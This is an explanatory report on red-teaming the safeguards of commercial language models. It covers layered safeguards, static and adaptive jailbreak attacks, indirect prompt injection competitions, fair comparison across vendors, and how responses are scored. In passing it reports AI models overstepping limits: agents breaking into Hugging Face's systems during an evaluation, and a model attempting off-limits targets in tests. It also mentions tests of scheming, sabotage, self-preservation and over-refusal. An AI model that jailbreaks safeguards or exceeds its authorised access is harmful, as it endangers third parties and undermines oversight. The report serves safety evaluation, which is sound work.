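# Red-teaming the safeguards of commercial language models: how it is done, how consistent refusals are, and what customers can ask providers for

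## What does a red-team exercise on a commercial model test?

Red teaming means attacking a system, with permission and a plan, to find where its defences fail. When the system is a commercial language model (a program that answers in text, like the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude), the attackers ask for help that the model should withhold, such as working malware, and see whether they can get it. The exercise tests the model's safeguards, which are all the measures the developer has trained into the model or built around it to stop it from giving harmful help.

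A refusal is any response that withholds the harmful help, including one where a separate filter steps in and the model never answers. A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets the model to give the help anyway. Over-refusal, the refusal of a harmless request, is an error in the other direction. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, count it as a failure too, because most people who ask a model for security help are defenders. (They write for Scale AI, which sells this kind of testing.)

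All of these terms depend on the word "harmful", but no neutral list of harmful requests exists, so in practice a red team tests a model against a policy that someone has set. In *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, the US and UK AI safety institutes called the category "often subjective" and noted that providers' rules and countries' expectations differ.

### History, to 2024

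The term "red team" comes from military war games, in which a red team played the enemy. Computer security specialists borrowed it for staged break-ins, and in 2022 two papers applied it to language models at scale. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used one model to write questions for a chatbot and a second to flag offensive replies. Half a million questions drew 18,444 offensive replies, a rate of 3.7%. When they trained the question-writing model to provoke offensive replies, the rate passed 40%, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", so most of them exploited the same weakness. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) instead used 324 crowdworkers, who made 38,961 attacks, though about 50 of the workers produced some 80% of them.

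Members of the public red-teamed models in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. According to the organisers' statement, Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, 2,244 people took part, holding 17,469 conversations with models from eight developers. Some of the 21 challenges, such as getting a model to do a sum wrong, had nothing to do with refusals, so "red-teaming" had a broader meaning there than in this report. In November 2024, the US and UK AI Safety Institutes published results from their parallel pre-release tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the first such results from the two institutes, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024). The US team got past the built-in safeguards in most cases using publicly available jailbreaks. The UK team, which also used private ones, did so routinely.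 These results apply to the models of their time and are little guide to how today's products would perform.

### The layers between a request and an answer

Several mechanisms can stop a harmful answer, and they act at different moments.

The innermost safeguard is the trained refusal. During training, the developer rewards the model for declining certain requests, so the tendency to refuse becomes part of the model itself. Ganguli and colleagues compared four versions of the same family of models at three sizes. The version trained on human preferences was harder to attack at larger sizes, while the other three showed no such trend. Training still changes refusal rates considerably. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published just before the release of its flagship GPT-6 Astra, reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with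 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

The next safeguard is the system prompt, text that the developer or a business building on the model places before the user's message to set the model's role and limits. It looks like a weak safeguard. One of the four versions in the 2022 study relied on a prompt of fourteen sample conversations, and it was not significantly easier or harder for attackers to break than the plain model. The same group's earlier tests, which used fixed questions, had suggested that prompting worked well. The models are old and a modern system prompt differs from fourteen sample conversations, but the results suggest that a safeguard can do well on fixed questions without making a model harder to break.

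A safety classifier is a separate model that reads requests or answers and blocks the dangerous ones. Anthropic added new classifiers to Claude Fable 5 when it launched the model in June 2026. Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, answers instead if a classifier detects a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy Fable 5's abilities into a rival, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic tuned the classifiers cautiously and said they would sometimes catch harmless requests, although they trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions. Kumari's *Explained* describes another kind of classifier, used by OpenAI, that monitors the model's internal signals while it is writing and can interrupt the response.

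Account monitoring is slower and looks across conversations for patterns that no single request reveals. OpenAI applies a stricter boundary to accounts it rates as higher risk, and Anthropic now keeps all traffic on its most capable class of models for 30 days, partly to catch attacks spread over many requests. A short test can miss account monitoring entirely. Auditors at the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, secretly tested four popular chatbots in spring 2026. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) lists account suspension among the safeguards the auditors set off, but one company suspended an investigator's account only after the testing had ended, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks*.

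Finally, access controls determine who can use which version of a model. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has the safeguards lifted in some areas. Anthropic at first offered Mythos 5 only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic (2026) likewise describes their successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, as two configurations of one model, with direct access to Mythos limited to vetted people and organisations.

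### One question, three results

The same question can get different responses depending on what surrounds the model. If someone asks the bare model why the flu vaccine changes every year, it explains how the virus mutates. If the provider has put a broad biology classifier on the API, the connection that lets a business's software call the model directly, the classifier flags the question because it is about viruses, and either a weaker model answers or the user gets no answer. An airline's booking assistant built on the same model has a system prompt that confines it to travel, so it offers to help with a flight.

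A tester would record an answer, a block and a polite change of subject, all from the same model. The block is clearly an over-refusal. The airline's change of subject is harder to classify, because it left a harmless question unanswered, but the airline wanted that for reasons unrelated to safety.

Real products also differ in this way. OpenAI runs a monitor that pauses Astra when the model seems to be taking an unauthorised action. In ChatGPT or Codex, its coding product, the user may get a chance to review the action and continue, but through the API the task stops. A red-team result therefore applies to a specific configuration, which includes the model version, filters, system prompt and account type. If a tester got past the safeguards on Mythos 5 and reported that "Claude" had complied, the report would be accurate for the underlying model but not for what the public can buy.

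### Static and adaptive attacks

Static attacks are prompts that the testers fix in advance and replay. They take little effort to run, and the same prompts are used on every model. In an adaptive attack, the attacker reads each answer and adjusts the next prompt, as a determined person would.

Anthropic's launch material for Fable 5 describes a static test and an adaptive one. In the static test, an outside partner sent the model single harmful requests about cyberattacks, both in plain form and using 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none. In the adaptive test, Anthropic gave an automated attacker 400 turns on a short hacking task and let it restart or rewind whenever a safeguard blocked it. On this test, the company claimed only that the model was more resistant than its earlier generally available models, which is a weaker claim than zero compliance.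 It added that the tasks were mostly simple, and that it had not yet seen a successful jailbreak of the production system on more complex and realistic ones. The static result is encouraging, but developers can prepare for public techniques, so if only one of the two results were available, I would want the adaptive one.

A universal jailbreak is one that works on most harmful requests in a domain. Red teams value these because an attacker who has one doesn't need a new jailbreak for each request. Each study sets its own threshold for how many requests a jailbreak must work on to count as universal. Anthropic reported that an external bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the flaws they find, had produced no universal jailbreaks against Fable 5 in over 1,000 hours of testing, but the UK institute made progress towards one in a brief initial testing period. Hours of testing therefore seem to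 be a poor measure of effort unless one also knows who did the testing. Anthropic thinks that preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible, and aims to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough that they can be caught before anyone uses them at scale.

### Capability tests and fixed benchmarks

A capability test measures what a model could do without restrictions, so testers often run it with safeguards off. The 2024 test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet by US AISI and UK AISI had four parts. Three measured capabilities (biology, cyber, and software and AI development), and the fourth measured how well the safeguards held. A month later, the same institutes published *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, which covers the same three capabilities but does not test safeguards. Although it is a government safety test, it gives buyers no evidence about refusals.

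Results from tests run without production safeguards can also be mistaken for evidence of how a commercial product behaves in normal use. In July 2026, during a cyber evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI's production safeguards were off at the time as part of its testing procedure. OpenAI believes those safeguards would have prevented the incident, though this rests on its own retrospective testing. In a later simulation, also without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach off-limits targets in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI cautions that such figures do not describe normal use.

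Still, the results of each kind of test are hard to interpret without the other. A jailbreak matters little unless the model can do the dangerous task, in which case even rare safeguard failures matter a great deal.

A fixed benchmark is a set list of prompts with a set scoring method. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), a Stanford project, ran five benchmarks on 24 models. One has 100 plainly unsafe prompts. Another has 450 prompts, some safe and some unsafe, to catch needless refusals as well as harmful answers. A third is the collection of 38,961 attacks from Ganguli and colleagues. Crowdworkers improvised those attacks against live models, adapting as they went, but the transcripts became static once they were used as a benchmark. Public leaderboards use benchmarks because they make comparison easy, but a fixed list cannot be used to search for weaknesses its makers did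 not think of. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) gives that search as the purpose of red teaming, which means taking up an adversary's mindset to find the weak points.

### Who runs the exercises

Developers have the most access and the most at stake. They can attack a safeguard before it ships, look inside the model, and, as OpenAI does, replay old jailbreaks to check that earlier fixes still hold. They also want to release the product, and they choose much of what the public learns about the results.

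Hired specialists bring skill and experience with more vendors' models, but the vendors are often their clients. Gray Swan (2026), a firm with a community of more than 23,000 red-teamers, evaluates models privately for AI laboratories and publishes its own comparisons. It says it pays for the public work itself, keeps editorial control and has a published policy on conflicts of interest. These precautions are sensible, but the firm still earns money from companies whose models it tests.

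Government institutes can get more access than most outsiders. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company gave the two institutes early versions of its classifiers, models ranging from wholly unprotected to fully safeguarded, internal documents, and the classifiers' scores as the testers worked. The testers could break an unprotected model first and then work through the layers of safeguards. An ordinary criminal has none of this access, so a break found this way shows what a very well-informed attacker could do. The arrangement is voluntary, and how much the public benefits depends on what is published. The American institute, now called CAISSI, has stopped publishing its research and has no permanent leader, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

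GAO's investigators tested four finished AI products with their safeguards in place. They had no special access and did not announce themselves, which stretches the usual idea of red teaming as an attack with permission. They got usable information from each of the four in under 12 hours, which shows that a bypass was possible on those products at the time. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that GAO agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials for statistical significance and that the tests did not support comparisons between the products.

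Independent researchers, such as the Stanford group, have less reason to flatter a vendor, but they usually see only the API's output. Kaiyom and colleagues also complained that outside evaluations are often opaque, citing a UK institute's report on five unnamed models. Some newer arrangements don't fit neatly into these categories. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and both have since said they would embed outside evaluators with "employee-like access", according to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*.

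Customers have the narrowest access and the most specific interest. A bank can attack the assistant it has built with its own system prompt, data and tools, a combination that a vendor's general tests are unlikely to cover. But it usually cannot see which layer produced a given result. GAO's auditors had the same problem when two companies removed parts of the investigators' chat histories, and the auditors could not tell whether a safeguard or an error was responsible. A customer also needs to arrange the exercise with its provider beforehand, because a red team may look just like an attacker to an account monitor.

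## How is one exercise run across several vendors' models?

A red-team result describes one configuration of one model, so testers comparing vendors have to put several configurations through the same exercise. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a measured harm rate depends on the model, the attack procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling together. Changing any of the last four can change the rate even if the model stays the same, so two vendors' rates are comparable only when those four match. Testers have to settle most of them before they send the first prompt.

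### The protocol

The exercise starts with a threat model, which describes the attacker the testers are imitating. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) divides the threat model into the exact criteria for a successful attack, the attacker's range of goals, and the conditions of the attack, such as resources and information. (All six researchers work at Microsoft, which sells AI models itself.) The choice of attacker can change which model ranks as safer. Suppose model A refuses almost every plain request but complies after an hour of persuasion, while model B complies with a few plain requests but persuasion never overturns its refusals. Model A is safer against a teenager who makes a few plain requests and leaves, but model B may be safer against a criminal who is willing to persist.

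The testers then list the harms to cover. For cyber misuse, Oathout and colleagues use eight kinds of attacker capability, from reconnaissance to data theft, and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate.

The wording of the attackers' instructions also matters. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and attack methods, with instructions ranging from an open order to make the AI behave badly to a single named risk with its own subcategories. They rewrote the instructions of five real exercises into 45 versions, had a language model write 100 attacks from each, and ran every attack against five models, for 22,500 attacks in total. Instructions that named either a whole domain of harm or one specific harm produced more successful attacks than instructions in between. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions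 included worked examples, and less often when they included explicit definitions of harm. Human attackers may respond differently to the same wording. Still, a team that revises its instructions between testing one vendor and the next could mistake the effect of the revision for a difference between the vendors.

Next, the team needs one rule for what a model should refuse, because vendors' policies differ. A poor rule can make the results meaningless. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined 160 prompts from an earlier study that were meant to break the usage policies of five large providers. The earlier study reported that 31% to 52% of the prompts succeeded without any jailbreak, depending on the model. But many of the prompts were harmless, such as a question about how adult websites sell subscriptions. Of the ten prompts on political activity, only one would clearly have led a model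 to break OpenAI's policy.

Testers can hold each vendor to its own policy, which shows whether vendors do what they promise but favours those that promise least. They can also use only requests that every vendor forbids. This gives the fairest ranking but leaves out the disputed areas where the products differ most. A customer may prefer to write its own rule because it knows what would hurt its business, but a vendor can then fail for something it openly allows. Ranking models on the requests that every vendor forbids and reporting the disputed ones separately is probably the most informative approach.

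A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on a set of only harmful requests, so the set also needs harmless requests on the same topics. Oathout and colleagues write four versions of a request on each topic and check that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises. For example, a model should explain how ransomware works but decline to write working ransomware.

The set of requests also has to be large enough to reveal rare failures. Kaur calculates that if a model fails on one request in a hundred, a tester needs 299 requests to bring the chance of seeing no failures below 5%. This assumes the requests are roughly independent, so twenty rewordings of one question would not count as twenty requests.

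Testers can also bias a request set by using a model to choose it. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared five language models, including Qwen3-VL, on five benchmarks. A Qwen model, made by Alibaba, helped remove the easy prompts from three of the benchmarks, and a Qwen safety model judged the answers on four. The filter may have lowered Qwen3-VL's scores by keeping prompts that are hard for Qwen models, while a judge from the same family may have raised them. The two effects won't necessarily cancel out.

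If one vendor's model gets more attempts per request than another's, its safeguards can look weaker for that reason alone. Chouldechova and colleagues describe the same problem in a study of jailbreak methods, which reported an 89% success rate for one method and 31% for another. For each request, the first method drew 392 responses and submitted the most promising one, while the second drew only one. If a request has a 1% chance of working on any single try, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is about 98%.

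Budgets in real exercises vary widely. Feffer and colleagues found engagements lasting from thirty minutes to two weeks. A team also has to choose whether to give each model the same money, time or number of attempts, because a hundred dollars buys more attempts on a cheap model and an hour allows more on a fast one. Money is the more realistic measure of what an attacker faces, but the number of attempts is more informative about the safeguard itself.

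Attackers' skills vary just as much. Any US resident over 18 could join the online qualifier of a pilot exercise for NIST, the US standards agency. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) reports that 457 people enrolled to attack three models. Other exercises use licensed professionals or security specialists. Vendors can be compared fairly with either the public or specialists if the same people attack every model. They should attack the models in random order, because they will try what they learn on one model against the next. It is harder to correct for experience with a single vendor's products, but publishing the attackers' backgrounds at least lets readers judge its effect.

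A stopping rule sets when work on a model ends: at the first success, when the budget runs out, or when the attacker gives up. If testers stop on one model after its first failure and keep going on another until they find something, the counts of failures mean different things. Results also become harder to compare if a vendor suspends the testers' account halfway and so shortens the test of its own model, which is one more reason to get permission beforehand. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) surveys 373 studies and calls for attempt budgets fixed in advance and evaluations tied to a locked model version. It found that organisations differ on protocols, threat models, budgets and judges, which makes comparison across models difficult.

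A successful exercise produces dangerous text, so the team has to decide in advance who may read it, where to store it and what to publish. Feffer and colleagues note that some researchers keep their attack instructions private to prevent misuse. But Chouldechova and colleagues warn that flaws in a comparison are often impossible to correct afterwards unless the team has logged its data in great detail. Deleting everything would make the result hard to check. The best compromise seems to be to restrict access to the full record and give everyone else a redacted version.

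### What to hold equal, or report

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house safety tests on each other's public models, and they published parallel reports on 27 August. OpenAI (2025) covers the tests of Anthropic's models, and *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) covers the tests of OpenAI's. Both reports are unusually open about their settings, and together they show that nearly every setting can skew a comparison.

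Testers first record the exact model version and the date, because vendors update their models often and sometimes barely change the name. Soon after the exercise, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.1 and found it significantly better than Claude Opus 4 on misuse, so a table that lists only "Claude Opus" could be out of date within weeks.

Testers also have to say whether they used the API or the consumer app. Both laboratories used the API, and Bowman and colleagues note that ChatGPT can include instructions and safety filters that the API lacks. If a vendor puts much of its protection into the app, an API test will make its safeguards look weaker than they are for consumers.

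The system prompt is hard to equalise across vendors. Anthropic's tests often used system prompts that encouraged cooperation, and under those prompts GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped with clearly harmful requests more readily than the testers had expected. The same text can also carry different weight with different vendors. OpenAI's API lets a business put its instructions in a separate developer message, which takes priority over the user's messages. In one OpenAI test, scores rose above 0.75 for GPT-4.1 and above 0.98 for o3, out of a perfect 1, when the testers used that message. Anthropic's API had no equivalent, so OpenAI left the developer message out of the comparison. That made the test more even but understated what a customer could get from OpenAI's models. A team has to choose between giving every model the same settings and giving each model the best settings its vendor offers, and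 a buyer will usually care more about the best settings.

Many models can reason, or work through a problem in writing before they answer, and testers can often switch this off. OpenAI mostly left reasoning on for Claude, while Anthropic switched it off for Claude in its main audit, so the two reports cover Claude under different settings. A model with reasoning is not always safer than one without it. In one of OpenAI's tests, Claude Sonnet 4 without reasoning did much better than Claude Opus 4 with it.

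Sampling settings, of which temperature is the best known, control how randomly a model chooses its words. Chouldechova and colleagues drew 49 responses to each of 100 harmful prompts under each of 49 settings, using two sizes of Llama 2, an older model from Meta. With one response per prompt, the attack success rate stayed near 20%, except at the highest temperatures. When they counted a prompt as broken if any of its 49 responses was harmful, the rate rose steadily with temperature. A difference in temperature between two vendors' models may therefore hardly affect the comparison when each prompt is run once, but affect it a great deal when each is run fifty times.

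Tools can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is. Anthropic's testers used a plain-text format for tool calls that they had designed around Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in about 6% of all transcripts, often by claiming to use a tool and then stopping. A model that fails at a harmful task this way can look like one that refused it, although Bowman and colleagues doubt that the problem changed their misuse results much.

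Both laboratories relaxed some of the safety filters outside their models for each other, because the filters would have blocked the tests. The results therefore leave out part of what a customer buys, and they leave out the most for the vendor that relies most on its filters.

### The OpenAI and Anthropic exercise

Both laboratories tested the same six models, but they attacked and scored them differently.

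| | OpenAI | Bowman and colleagues (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Other laboratory's models | Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini |
| Own models, for comparison | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini | Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Topics | Obeying the system prompt, jailbreaks, invented facts, scheming | Misuse, over-refusal, flattery, whistleblowing, self-preservation, sabotage |
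| Main test of refusals | 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 variations | About 1,250 long conversations per model with an AI attacker that wrote its messages as it went |
| Scoring | Automatic grader, with manual review of many errors | Claude Opus 4, which usually could not tell which model it was scoring |

OpenAI chose its 60 questions to cover what its own policies prohibit, so Claude was tested against a competitor's rules. The main measure averaged the scores on the most harmful tenth of the attempts, which gives a few bad failures a lot of weight. The four reasoning models (o3, o4-mini and the two Claudes) generally held up well, though each failed at least a few times. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were clearly weaker. The Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini, but after reading many of the errors, OpenAI concluded that most of this gap came from mistakes by its grader, which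 tended to mark Claude's more nuanced refusals as failures. heise online's *Jailbreak or drug lab?* reported that the GPT models did better on this test, especially o3. OpenAI's own account supports only the conclusion that the reasoning models beat the two without reasoning, and the order among the reasoning models is uncertain.

The Claude models also resisted certain requests in rarely used languages, apparently because they did not understand them. A later version with better language skills could lose that protection.

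In another OpenAI test, each model played a maths tutor who must guide a student without giving away the answer, and the attackers used ordinary persuasion. The two best models were Claude Sonnet 4 without reasoning and o3. Sonnet 4 resisted appeals to outside authority or pity but failed more often when a message claimed that the rules had changed. The pattern was reversed for o3, so the order of the two depended partly on the mix of attacks.

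In its main audit, Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated most with misuse. They helped with requests about drugs, bombs and terrorist attacks, and a direct request was usually enough. Claude Opus 4 showed many of the same behaviours but resisted more, and Claude Sonnet 4 seemed about as cautious as o3. Anthropic then ran a second automated attacker 50 times on each model, using many short attempts. The GPT models were again somewhat easier to misuse, but this time o3 was no better than the Claude models. How o3 compared with the Claude models therefore depended on the attacker, even when the same laboratory did the testing.

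Of the six models, o3 refused inappropriately most often, in about 4% of Anthropic's transcripts, compared with less than 1% for Claude Sonnet 4. The scenarios were deliberately extreme, so ordinary users would see different rates. OpenAI's report gives a refusal rate of up to 70% for the Claude models, but on tests of factual knowledge with web browsing switched off. The models were mostly declining to guess at things like a person's date of birth. Those refusals make the models less useful but don't show how they treat harmful requests, so the 70% and 4% figures aren't comparable.

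Both laboratories warned against ranking the models on these results. OpenAI said it was not aiming for an "apples-to-apples" comparison, because each laboratory had better access to its own models and knew them better. Bowman and colleagues wanted broad impressions of which behaviours were present, and said the absolute scores from their main audit had no meaning because the scores depended on a fairly arbitrary set of 250 starting instructions. Each laboratory found areas where its rival's models did as well as its own or better, which makes the reports more credible. The laboratories also exchanged results before publication to reduce the chance of serious misunderstandings.

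The six models are too old to represent what a customer can buy now. OpenAI had released GPT-5 before the reports came out, and by July 2026 testers were comparing GPT-5.6 Sol with Claude Fable 5. The exercise's methods are still useful.

### Replaying attacks found on one vendor's model

One of OpenAI's tests measured whether a model keeps to its system prompt when the user pushes against it. OpenAI took conversations that human red-teamers had found while working with particular OpenAI models and replayed the user's side, word for word, to the other models. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 did better than o3. OpenAI said this was to be expected because the examples were found using its own models, and that other models might have weaknesses the test did not cover.

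A made-up example shows how large the bias can be. Suppose models A and B each fail on 100 of 1,000 possible attack conversations, with 20 of those failures in common. A red team works only with A, finds all 100 of its failures and saves them. When the team replays the saved conversations on both models, A fails on all 100 and B fails on 20, although neither model is safer. If the team had worked only with B, A would have looked safer.

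Long conversations add a second problem. In the original conversation, the red-teamer wrote the next message in response to A's answer. On replay, B gives a different answer but still receives the message written for A, so the replay is a static attack.

The bias can also favor the vendor whose model supplied the attacks. That vendor can train its next model to resist them, and the new model may then do better on the set than a rival model that wasn't trained on them. OpenAI runs this set routinely and publishes the results, so its newer models may have gained some advantage this way. The direction of the bias is therefore unclear unless the vendor says what it trained on. In two other tests, where models had to keep a secret from the user, the Claude models matched or slightly exceeded o3, which gives the result here some independent support.

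Anthropic had likewise designed its blackmail and leak scenarios around Claude's known problems. It had to modify them before it could run them on o3 and o4-mini, so the results for those two models were not directly comparable with the rest.

Testers can reduce the bias by collecting attacks on every model with the same effort, replaying each collection on all the models, and reporting results separately for each collection. In the example above, each model would fail on all the attacks collected on it and 20 of those collected on the other, so the tie would be obvious.

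### Three designs

Replaying a fixed set of prompts is cheap and repeatable, and it suits a customer who wants to know whether last month's update made a model worse. Oathout and colleagues put the same 1,849 single-message prompts to six models. Like any static test, a replay reveals little about how a model handles an attacker who adjusts. When Ma and colleagues tested five language models with both benchmarks and jailbreak attacks, Grok 4.1 Fast came last on the benchmarks but second under attack.

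In an equal-budget adaptive attack, the team starts from scratch on each model with the same budget. FAR.AI, an AI safety research group, used a version of this design in July 2026 to attack four leading models under identical conditions and estimate what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak each one reliably (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). The estimated costs differed more than a hundredfold. Replay bias largely disappears because the attackers look for each model's own weak points. This is the best of the three designs for most customers who want to compare vendors.

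The exercise still measures one team with one set of methods. A team that knows one vendor's models well will find their weaknesses sooner, and a model that the team fails to break within the budget might be broken by someone more skilled. The attack must also have the right strength. Kaur shows that an attack that works 90% of the time on safe and unsafe models alike can't distinguish them. An attack that never works would be just as useless for ranking. A short pilot can show whether the chosen attack separates the models.

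An open competition invites many people to attack several models whose names are hidden. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes one held on Gray Swan's platform and sponsored by the UK institute and leading AI developers. It tested indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page, rather than whether models refuse a user's own request. The organisers gave the models different random names for each participant and listed them alphabetically by those names, so neither a model's reputation nor its place on the list could steer people towards it. The 464 participants held 271,588 chats and produced 8,648 successful attacks.

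With that many people, a competition finds attacks that a small team would miss. It is less reliable for ranking models, because participants choose where to spend their time. An earlier competition on the platform paid its winners, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), and depending on the rules, prize money may draw people towards the easiest model to break. Participants in the 2026 competition also saw each response before deciding whether to submit it for judging. About 13% of submissions succeeded but only about 3% of chats did, so a comparison based on submissions partly reflects how selective participants were. Participants may also learn which model they are attacking even when its name is hidden, because models sometimes identify themselves, as Anthropic's testers noticed.

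One design can supply attacks for another. Gray Swan adds successful competition entries to its benchmarks, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds of its prompt-injection contest between late 2025 and August 2026, so there is a regular supply of new attacks. A customer could do the same on a small scale by attacking each vendor's model with an equal budget, recording each successful attack and the model it worked on, and replaying the collection after every update. The replay would show whether the saved attacks still worked, but the customer would need a new adaptive round to look for other weaknesses.

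## How is a response scored as a refusal or a failure?

A red-teaming exercise on several models can produce thousands of responses, and a judge has to decide which of them count as failures. The judge may be a person but is often another model, and the choice of judge can greatly change the measured failure rate. Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, gave the same 900 responses from one model to eight AI judges with the same written instructions. One judge classified 1.0% of the responses as complying with the harmful request, and another classified 24.8% as complying.

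### Between refusing and complying

Suppose someone asks a model how to steal payment card data. The model could refuse outright or supply a working method, but many responses fall in between. It could explain how shops protect card data, which is a safe answer to a different question. It could describe card theft in general terms, as a newspaper article would, or give half of a method and stop. It could give a complete method that doesn't work, or apologise for being unable to help and then supply a method. Two careful testers who can only choose between "refused" and "complied" may well label the same response differently.

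Bin Safi used four labels: refusal, evasion, compliance and gibberish. The reference judge labelled 52.0% of the 900 responses as something other than a refusal, but only 16.9% as compliance. A tester could honestly publish either number as the model's failure rate. The line between refusal and evasion also depended on small decisions. Bin Safi counted protective answers, such as one about protecting card data, as evasions rather than refusals, which raised one judge's non-refusal rate by 8.9 percentage points. Two further changes to the labelling brought the total rise to 16.3 points, while the same judge's compliance rate hardly changed.

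Testers also disagree about whether a response counts as a failure when the model tries to help but gets the answer wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) uses a five-level scale from explicit refusal to full compliance, and counts partial compliance or anything above it as harmful. On this scale, malicious code that would never run is still a failure if the model was trying to comply. Knight, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *FORTRESS*, object to evaluations that claim a successful jailbreak when the instructions would not work. Counting any attempt to comply is the better test of a safeguard, because the next version of the model may get the method right, but counting only usable help is a better measure of the danger today.

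### Ways of judging

Early benchmarks detected refusals by searching each response for phrases such as "sorry". Keyword matching takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but Knight and colleagues call it brittle, because a model may refuse in its first paragraph and comply in its second. Keyword matching also misses refusals that use unexpected words.

A general rubric is one set of scoring instructions for every request. It is quick to write, but the judge must work out what counts as dangerous detail on topics as different as fraud and nerve agents. It can also mislead a weak judge. Bin Safi's rubric described evasion partly by outward signs such as fiction, roleplay and disclaimers, but some jailbreaks produce harmful answers in those styles. Three small judges labelled most of these answers as evasions. On a second set of 900 responses, one of the three labelled no responses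 as compliance, yet it agreed with the reference judge on 78.0% of the set because most responses were clear refusals. A tester who looked only at the agreement figure would have trusted a judge that could not detect a failure. Bin Safi's remedy is to publish how often each judge used each label. This judge's counts, 180 evasions and no compliance, are reason enough for a person to read the evasions.

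A request-specific rubric is a list of questions, written in advance, about what a harmful answer to one specific request would contain. The judge then only has to check whether the response contains it. Writing the questions takes time, and they can miss harmful help the writer did not foresee. These rubrics also suit static attacks better than adaptive ones, because nobody can write the questions before the request exists.

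A panel of model judges votes on each decision. Voting helps when the judges make different mistakes, but *A Coin Flip for Safety* found topics on which judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong.

Human experts supply the standard for checking all the other methods, but they are slow and expensive, and they also disagree with one another. When two of Bin Safi's annotators labelled the same responses, they agreed on 85.0% of them in one set and 78.9% in the other. People and the reference judge disagreed most about evasions, agreeing on fewer than half of the responses that the judge had labelled as evasions.

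### FORTRESS

FORTRESS, which Knight and colleagues built at Scale AI, shows how a request-specific rubric works in practice. Its public set has 500 harmful requests about weapons of mass destruction and explosives, political violence and terrorism, and crime. Experienced red-teamers wrote them while attacking models from several developers in roughly equal shares, to limit the bias from finding attacks on one vendor's model. The red-teamers were not specialists in every field they covered, and Knight and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked the expertise of real attackers.

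The writer of each request also wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions about the response, such as whether it names specific ingredients for an explosive. The questions are meant to detect help that goes beyond what someone could easily find elsewhere. Three models (o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) answer every question, and the majority answer counts. A response's harm score is the percentage of questions answered "yes", and a model's risk score is its average harm score over all requests.

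If a request has five questions, a safe general answer should score 0 and half a method might score 40. An apology followed by the full method would score 100, because the questions concern the content, not the tone. However, every question has the same weight, so naming one ingredient can count as much as giving the assembly instructions. The average also doesn't show how harm is distributed across responses. A model would get a risk score of 20 whether every response earned one "yes" out of five, or one response in five earned all five and the rest were refusals. A risk score is therefore not an attack success rate, and a buyer who cares about complete, usable answers would also need the distribution of scores.

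Each harmful request is paired with a harmless one on the same topic. For example, if the harmful request asks how to repeat a historical crime today, the harmless one asks what happened. A single cheaper model checks whether each response to a harmless request is a refusal, and the percentage of refusals is the over-refusal score. Among the 26 models that Knight and colleagues tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest risk score, 14.09, but it also refused 21.8% of the harmless requests, more than any other model.

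The panel's answers matched those of human reviewers 89.05% of the time. Before publication, Knight and colleagues discarded the 60 rubrics on which people and the panel agreed least. This probably made the benchmark more reliable, but the 89% therefore describes requests that suit automatic scoring. The panel's majority vote barely outscored its best member, o3, on F1, a measure that combines missed harms and false alarms (92.98 against 92.90). A stronger argument for the panel is that all three judges come from companies whose models are in the test, and a majority vote stops any one company's model from deciding the result.

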